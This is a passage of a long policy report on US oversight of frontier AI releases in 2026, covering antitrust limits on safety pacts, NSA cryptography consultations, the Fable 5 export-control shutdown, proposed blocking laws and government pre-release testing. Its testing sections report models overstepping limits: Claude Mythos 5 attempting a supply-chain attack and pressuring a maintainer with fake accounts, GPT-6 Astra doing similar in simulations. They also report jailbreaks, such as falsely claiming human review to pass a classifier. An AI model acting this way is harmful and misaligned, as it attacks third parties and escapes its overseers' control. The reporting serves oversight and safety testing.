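The most relevant letters for frontier developers concern antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. An agreement between AI companies to pause development is a hard case because it limits how fast rivals improve their products.

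An agreement between AI companies to pause development may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a firm can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies could argue that a pause differs from a ban on price competition, but the claim that racing was unsafe closely resembles the engineers' defence.

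Sharing safety findings is easier to justify. A warning that a certain trick gets past a model's safeguards helps rivals fix the same flaw and need not affect prices or release dates. The antitrust risk rises when companies give each other access to unreleased models, since each may learn what the other plans to sell. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only those already publicly released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this example in comments to regulators and relays a suggestion that antitrust concerns may be holding back joint work on unreleased systems.

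These worries became a practical problem in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four consumers sued the companies, arguing that a slowdown would make their paid AI subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to an agreement to slow down, but not to one company slowing down alone.

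The plaintiffs rely on public statements instead of leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then said that his company did not intend to wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint uses the first remark as evidence that the companies understood the risk and the second as evidence of intent. A court may reject these allegations, but they suggest that a company should ask for antitrust advice and wait for the answer before it acts.

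The Justice Department handles such questions through business review letters. A company writes to the department's Antitrust Division describing conduct it proposes but has not begun, and supplies the documents the Division needs. The Division can say it does not presently intend to sue, say it might, or decline to answer. It then publishes the request and the reply. The Division has no firm deadline, though it has offered to answer some questions about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days.

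A favourable letter states the Division's intentions at the time of writing. The Division can still sue later, although its rules state that it has never brought a criminal case against a firm that had made full and true disclosure. The letter does not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law. The consumers who sued in September for triple damages could have done so even if the companies had obtained a favourable letter.

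A 2014 letter from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division shows how the process might work for safety findings. CyberPoint, a security company, planned a service for firms to share information about cyberattacks. It told the Division that members would not exchange competitively sensitive details such as prices, and the Division said it did not intend to challenge the plan. AI developers could make a similar case for a service that shares ways to defeat AI safeguards, but not for an agreed six-month delay, because the delay itself would restrain competition.

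The official answer might also be no. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means keeping competitors out, which is a reasonable worry when the largest firms want to set the pace for everyone.

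Some lawyers think the companies don't need a new exemption for most of what they want to do. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. For example, under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. This protection would suit a shared programme of safety research much better than a pact to delay products.

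### The December 2026 cryptography consultations

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a different question in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies had to decide whom to tell. Attackers could use the details if they were published, but if the companies told nobody, the banks and agencies that rely on the affected systems would not know to replace them.

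Anthropic had an easier choice in July, when it published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped find. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. Other researchers could therefore study the results without putting anyone's data at immediate risk.

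The later findings did affect systems in use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks with the government had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

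What the government asked them to do is disputed. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report, citing unnamed people, that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. On December 8 the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

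OpenAI had already restricted some of this work. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that in mid-November the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen may have been acting on a government request or on his own alarm.

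The first public result of the talks was advice to people outside the AI industry. On December 2 the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. It advised operators to list where they use vulnerable methods and to give priority to hardware that they can't easily update later. An AI company could have published the same advice, but it has no authority over operators of military networks.

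Three days later, the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They supported the government's call for a faster transition and promised to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The public record clearly supports only an agreement that the companies would tell the government first, coordinate what they told everyone else, and back the transition.

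They defended their research and did not announce a pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They described the precautions as their own. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and withheld their methods, and they were adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks. The statement gives the government no veto over further research or the release of the models.

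The consultation seems to have helped with disclosure. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected and that they welcomed it. It is much harder to tell whether the government gave good advice about the research itself, since neither side has published any questions or written replies. An informal request from the NSA may carry more weight than the word "advice" implies, because the agency also has a role in the early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

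### Writing a useful question

Suppose Larkfield asks CAISI whether its model is safe to release. No official can answer that, because the question doesn't specify who would get the model, and "safe" could mean anything from harmless to no worse than a rival's product. A cautious official will tell Larkfield only what it already knows, that it should carry out a thorough risk assessment.

In a better letter, Larkfield first names the version of the model, describes its safeguards and lists the intended customers. It reports what its tests found, including how easily testers got past the safeguards. It should also admit what it hasn't done. If nobody has tried the model against the older software that many hospitals use, the official needs to know that as much as the test score.

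Larkfield then lists its options, which are to release the model to everyone on March 1, give it only to software makers and security firms until June, or hold it back until the safeguards improve. This lets the official compare the options instead of judging the model in the abstract. Larkfield might ask whether the official knows of any threat to hospitals that makes a limited release in March too early, and whether its list of first users leaves out a company whose software the model can attack.

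The letter should explain the deadline and what the developer will do if no answer arrives by then. Larkfield might need an answer by February 10 because it signs customer contracts the next day. If it hears nothing, it will choose the limited release. With this information, the official can judge how much a late answer would matter, and Larkfield can't later present the agency's silence as consent.

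Larkfield should ask the NSA about threats, the AI Office about the AI Act, and the Justice Department about agreements with rivals. It should ask each agency to reply in writing and list the facts it relied on. If part of the answer is secret, the agency could at least confirm in writing which option it advised.

### How guidance fails

Officials often give vague advice because a precise answer exposes them to blame. "Use appropriate safeguards" can never turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't help Larkfield decide what to do. Advice can also become vague when agencies speak at the same time with different emphases. In the week of the cryptography warnings, the NSA called for the move to new encryption to accelerate immediately, while a separate statement from the NSA and two other government bodies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, but even cybersecurity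 experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

Late advice may be worse than none if the firm has waited for it. The FDA's 70 days suit a device that takes years to develop, but a frontier developer might release several models in that time. Antitrust guidance for AI companies has been even slower. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026), took comments until May 21.

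The department announced the return of business review letters only on July 8, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026). The consumers sued the AI companies ten weeks later. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still carried a debate over whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance from the agencies.

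Agencies can shorten the wait by publishing answers to common questions before anyone asks. A developer can help by asking while it is still planning its tests, when they are easy to change in response to the answer. If Larkfield asks a week before release, it will probably get a hurried answer or none.

Advice based on partial facts is especially dangerous because it can look clear and prompt. A company may leave out facts deliberately to get an answer it can use, but an honest company can also omit them by mistake. Larkfield's policy team might describe the January model without knowing that engineers have since enabled it to run for days unattended. Officials who approved a limited release in January might have objected to the updated version.

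For this reason, the person who signs the letter should check it with the engineers who know the model best, and someone should compare the facts in the reply with the model again just before release. If they no longer match, Larkfield should send a correction and ask whether the advice still stands. If the agency can't answer in time, Larkfield should decide as if it had never received the advice.

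## When advice becomes permission: US model releases in 2026

At the start of 2026, an American developer could ask the government about a release and ignore the answer. By the end of June, though Congress had passed no new law, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had cut back a launch at officials' request.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. In a June essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the model had revealed a potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. Officials acted before they had a policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes the Commerce Department deciding who could use the strongest model while the intelligence agencies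 fought it for control.

The White House then drafted an executive order. An early version would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web. President Trump called off the signing on May 21 over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, was much weaker.

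The signed order made the review voluntary and cut it to at most 30 days. The NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to identify "covered frontier models", and developers help officials choose the "trusted partners" who receive them next. The text in the Federal Register disclaims any mandatory licence and contains no penalty for staying out. However, the 30-day limit covers only the time before trusted partners get the model, not how long the public may then have to wait.

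It also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, officials set the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short. Within ten days of the signing, the government showed it had a way to deal with a developer whose release worried it.

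### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden tasks.

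At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply. The department was using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known time the United States had used those powers in this way.

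The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had described the work to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. It is unclear whether the government asked Amazon to run the tests.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

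Anthropic had a stake in that result, but an outside expert also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the response "seems way out of line" with the contents of the Amazon report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She had received the report from Anthropic.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

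Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached, based on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic therefore risked another shutdown if it stopped cooperating, even though the June order described cooperation as voluntary.

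### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. On June 26, at the government's request, it instead began what OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) went further, reporting that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies.

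OpenAI agreed, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It went along because it thought this was the "strongest path to broader availability" within weeks. It seems to have expected that refusing would delay wider access longer than agreeing would.

On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that report as evidence that official approval had become normal practice. OpenAI had waited 12 days, a modest delay for a model with new hacking abilities. But nobody had told the public what the company needed to prove in that time, or what would happen if it failed.

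### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. The White House said the framework was finished on time, but described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group also wants to know which companies are taking part and what legal authority the framework rests on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

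The government replied on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government claimed exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal communications.

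Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the exact hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals might learn which attacks worry the NSA. Those risks don't explain why the government can't publish a deadline, the name of the office that decides, or the procedure for challenging a decision. A new developer can't follow rules it hasn't seen. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops a company from sharing a model with foreign governments. A developer that wants UK AISI to test its model would need the answer before it signed up.

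### What developers got in return

The order called for the government to protect participating companies' confidential information and intellectual property, and it let them help choose the first outside users. Separately, it created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate fixes for software flaws. The Congressional Research Service expected closer security cooperation as another benefit, but it warned that officials might ask probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results, and that hackers might target the federal systems that stored the answers.

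The order gives developers no protection from lawsuits. Under section 5(c), it creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the government or any other person. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, might hand over its model for 30 days and then release it with official encouragement. If a criminal then used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue, and Larkfield couldn't use the order to have the case dismissed. If officials instead kept asking for more time before release, Larkfield couldn't use the order to hold them to 30 days.

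The secret framework may contain other promises, but it would need a statutory basis to override the state law under which the hospital would sue, and the order cites none. The scheme therefore gives developers much less than OpenAI requested in 2025, when it proposed pairing voluntary testing with liability protection.

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly gained the freedom to sell their models. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government a good deal in return: expanded early access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, a significant amount of computing power, and advance copies of its threat reports. It said these commitments partly reflected existing work, so the shutdown did not produce all of them. But a company is in a poor position to refuse terms while its best products are offline.

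### Licensing without a law

Critics with different political views have called this a de facto licensing system, meaning that developers need official consent in practice although no law requires it. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the argument on June 26 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials granting a licence, knew what a company had to do to get one. Ball has an interest in the matter, having announced a move to OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

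Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank usually critical of Trump, reached a similar conclusion. Conner worries most about abuse, since a president could let one political party use a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while approving a rival's. Conner doesn't show that either has happened, but the framework is secret, so outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

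Heath (2026) raises a related legal objection in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass the normal rulemaking process. Under that process, agencies publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court. Export controls make the problem worse because the main export control statute exempts decisions under it from most of the usual court review of agency action.

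The word "licensing" fits the Anthropic case well because Commerce imposed a licence requirement, then removed it in return for promises about future models. It fits the OpenAI case less well because officials made a request, and no company has tested what happens after a refusal. Two cases in one month also can't show how the government has treated every later release.

Other critics think the order did too little. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. That objection is compatible with Ball's and Conner's, because a review that is too weak to constrain a company that ignores it can still let officials punish another company arbitrarily.

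### The case for the government

The danger was real, and Anthropic was among those who said so. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If officials believed someone had found a way to get those abilities out of Fable 5, which was already open to the public, they could not wait months for a new regulation.

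Congress had also not given any agency the power to halt a dangerous AI model for a few days, so officials used a power they already had. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

These points justify a brief stop better than they justify controls that lasted 18 days. Officials could have checked whether Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers anything unusual by giving older models the same task, which should take days at most. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked this particular technique, which suggests that the technique was the main concern, though officials may have had secret evidence of a greater danger.

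Export controls were also a poor fit for the risk. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while Anthropic's own foreign-born safety researchers lost access to it. Developers also drew a discouraging lesson about testing. Anthropic had let the US government attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this did not protect it three days later. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extraordinarily strong.

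### The government's own interests

The officials who review frontier models also want to use them. On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency eager to get a model may review it leniently, or use the review to press its developer for better terms.

The NSA has a conflict because it both defends American systems and spies on foreign ones. During 30 days of early access, a model might find a flaw in software that hospitals and foreign governments both use. The NSA could tell the software's maker, which would protect the hospitals, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. The clearinghouse is meant to get such flaws fixed, and no public evidence shows that the NSA has withheld any. Still, a developer could reasonably ask the agency to promise to report any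 flaws the model finds.

The same agencies also set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that this leaves nobody outside them to catch errors, and notes that there are no established criteria for choosing trusted partners. It suggests having federally funded research centres assess the standards. That would add expertise, though the Defense Department would choose the centres.

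The Pentagon had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk", so any action against Anthropic in June was bound to look like retaliation. The evidence on motive is mixed. Officials also restricted OpenAI's launch, even though OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work with the Pentagon, which suggests that they were worried about the models as well as about one company. OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order that evening. But Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, so the difference in treatment doesn't prove bias. Written reasons in June would have made the government's motive much easier to judge.

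### Proposals for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for a law that would let government officials "block or deter" releases with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, without giving them overly broad powers. Writing a law that does both is difficult.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

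Such a law would almost certainly have prevented the June shutdown. Commerce would have had to explain to a judge how a technique that worked on weaker public models created an imminent billion-dollar risk. But the same test could protect a dangerous release. Suppose Commerce learns that Larkfield's model can break into hospital networks, but Commerce can't name a criminal who plans to use it. Larkfield would argue that the harm is not imminent. By the time Commerce finds an attacker, the model may already be on sale.

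The draft also made the government's task harder in other ways. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The wording does favour release, although a judge could hardly ignore that harm, since the threshold for acting depends on it.

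Hashim compares the Anthropic draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and Commerce could never set standards for what counts as safe. But Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

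Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After days of criticism, the company said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. That fear is understandable after June, but a law written to prevent a repeat of those events could leave the government unable to act in a worse case.

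In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, and limits on how fast AI improves itself. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

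This plan deals with a danger that a pre-release review can miss. If Larkfield uses its model internally for six months before selling it, the model could escape or help build a more dangerous successor during that time. But the plan is an early outline, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

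OpenAI proposed a lighter system in June. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before its release but could not block the release, and if CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that how strong this requirement is depends on CAISI's capacity. On its small budget, CAISI could easily miss deadlines when several companies release models in the same month. Developers would then have little reason to support increasing its budget.

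A deadline protects companies from endless delay, and a critical report might embarrass one into waiting. But OpenAI's system provides no way to stop a developer that reads an alarming report and releases the model anyway. Conner instead proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. According to SmarterX, Ball would have the government certify independent auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework, instead of approving models one at a time. Ball's approach would suit a company that releases models often, but it would still need an emergency power for a company that fails its audit.

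A sensible law could combine parts of these proposals. An agency could order a short stop on its own authority, perhaps for a week, if it gave written reasons. To extend the stop, it would have to convince a judge, who would weigh the harm of blocking the model against the harm of releasing it. In the Fable case, this process would have given officials time to check Amazon's report and given Anthropic a hearing within days.

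### What to settle before a review

Congress may take years to pass such a law. Until then, a developer and an agency can agree on some terms in writing before the developer hands anything over. A letter from an official may not bind the government in court, but it makes a later change of position easier to see and harder to defend.

They should start by clarifying what the review covers. Larkfield needs to know whether its model qualifies for review, whether a later update counts as a new model, and whether it may share the model with UK AISI in the meantime. The NSA can answer yes or no without revealing its test.

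The criteria should identify the findings that would justify a delay. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks that could help. It rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Officials shouldn't adopt the companies' scale unchanged, since a developer benefits when a jailbreak gets a low score, but they could publish their own version.

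A deadline is useful only if both sides know what happens when it passes. If it passes without an answer, it may be reasonable to let Larkfield release a model that stays on its own servers. If Larkfield plans to publish the weights, which it could never recall, the release should wait for an answer. The deadline should also cover the whole period before public release, which the 30 days in the June order do not.

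If the agency wants a delay, it should put its reasons in writing and describe the evidence in enough detail for Larkfield's engineers to reproduce the problem. If any of the evidence is classified, the agency can show it to staff with security clearances. Anthropic's engineers began with verbal evidence and a report that they believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order.

Equal treatment means the agency checks whether rival models have the same capability before it restricts one. If they do, it should restrict them all or explain why it treats them differently. The same principle applies to early users. If officials help choose 20 companies to receive a model first, they should publish how others can apply, since a small hospital may need the model to find flaws in its systems as much as a large bank does.

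Finally, Larkfield should know who can overturn the decision. The order creates no right of appeal, but an agency could agree to have a senior official reconsider a refusal within five days. That official would come from outside the review team and outside any office that is buying the model or in a dispute with the company. If the agency won't agree even to that, Larkfield should plan its launch assuming the government may stop it without warning.

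## Having a government body test the model

A government test of an unreleased model begins with a voluntary agreement between the developer and the testing body. The agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026 cover joint research and tests before and after release. They allow work in classified settings, and staff from other federal agencies may take part. According to NIST, CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, so the terms are likely to change when the government's priorities do. These agreements are separate from the NSA's 30-day early-access scheme.

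An agreement doesn't guarantee a test. UK AISI said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every model and chose which to test by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the model was. The institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

### Choosing the risks and the access

The testers then decide which dangers to look for. UK AISI has concentrated on chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on society, AI agents that act with little supervision, and the strength of safeguards. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that its staff try to map how an ability could lead to real harm before they design a test. For Larkfield, the imaginary developer, the path might run from finding a flaw in hospital software to encrypting patient records. Models can do well in one area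 of hacking and badly in another, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. Ideally the testers also decide beforehand which score would count as dangerous. Otherwise Larkfield could argue afterwards that any result was acceptable.

If testers can use only the public interface and the model refuses to write an attack, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. They can find out by testing a version without safeguards. Internal documents also help them find weak points in the safeguards faster.

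Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both agencies model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected and a list of known weaknesses. The company also let testers see the scores its classifiers gave each attempt, so they could refine their attacks.

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access and switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) points out that this exposed some failures that would be much harder for a criminal to reach. Deep access therefore helps testers find failures to fix, but it exaggerates how easily an outsider could exploit them. To measure that, testers should also attack the finished product with the bans switched on.

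Removing safeguards can make the test dangerous. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and no cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems rely on) by submitting malicious code to a public software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

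The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They stopped all related evaluations. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm and that it has since improved its monitoring and isolation of models. It no longer provides internet access as standard in cyber tests. Before handing over an unprotected model, Larkfield should ask what the model will be able to reach and who can stop a run.

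### The time allowed and the tests

UK AISI has piloted three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they reveal a worrying ability, staff spend another one to two weeks trying harder to draw it out, partly by hand. A large jump in ability can justify several weeks of expert work. If Larkfield hands over its model four weeks before launch, the first two levels could take the whole month and leave no time for fixes.

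Many of the automated tests are sets of questions, with an AI model marking the answers against criteria that experts wrote. These tests cover a wide range of topics with few resources, but UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. In agent tests, the model being tested gets tools and a goal. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model must find data hidden on a target computer.

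Experts also probe the model directly, for example by asking for help with each step of a crime, though they usually try each scenario only once. The slowest method is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine. An uplift study could measure how much Larkfield's model helps a novice criminal, which an agent test can't do because the model works alone.

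### The private report, the fixes and the published results

Testers can report problems while testing is still under way. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. Then it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

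UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. More than a dozen vulnerability reports led to changes such as extra training for classifiers and corrected product settings.

Anthropic describes similar work. Government testers got past one early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the vulnerability. Another attack exposed a weakness so general that the company restructured its safeguards.

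These accounts are good evidence that government testers find real flaws. But the companies wrote them and chose the examples, and neither company says how many flaws remained unfixed at release. Anthropic was still using one recent universal jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published its account. NIST confirms that CAISI identified security issues at both companies, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

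UK AISI publishes only part of what it finds. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that the institute withholds proprietary and security-sensitive information, and keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results. It does publish findings that a developer might dislike. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Larkfield and its testers should agree on what each may publish before the work starts, because Larkfield will have a stronger motive to object once it has seen a bad result.

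### What a public tester can add

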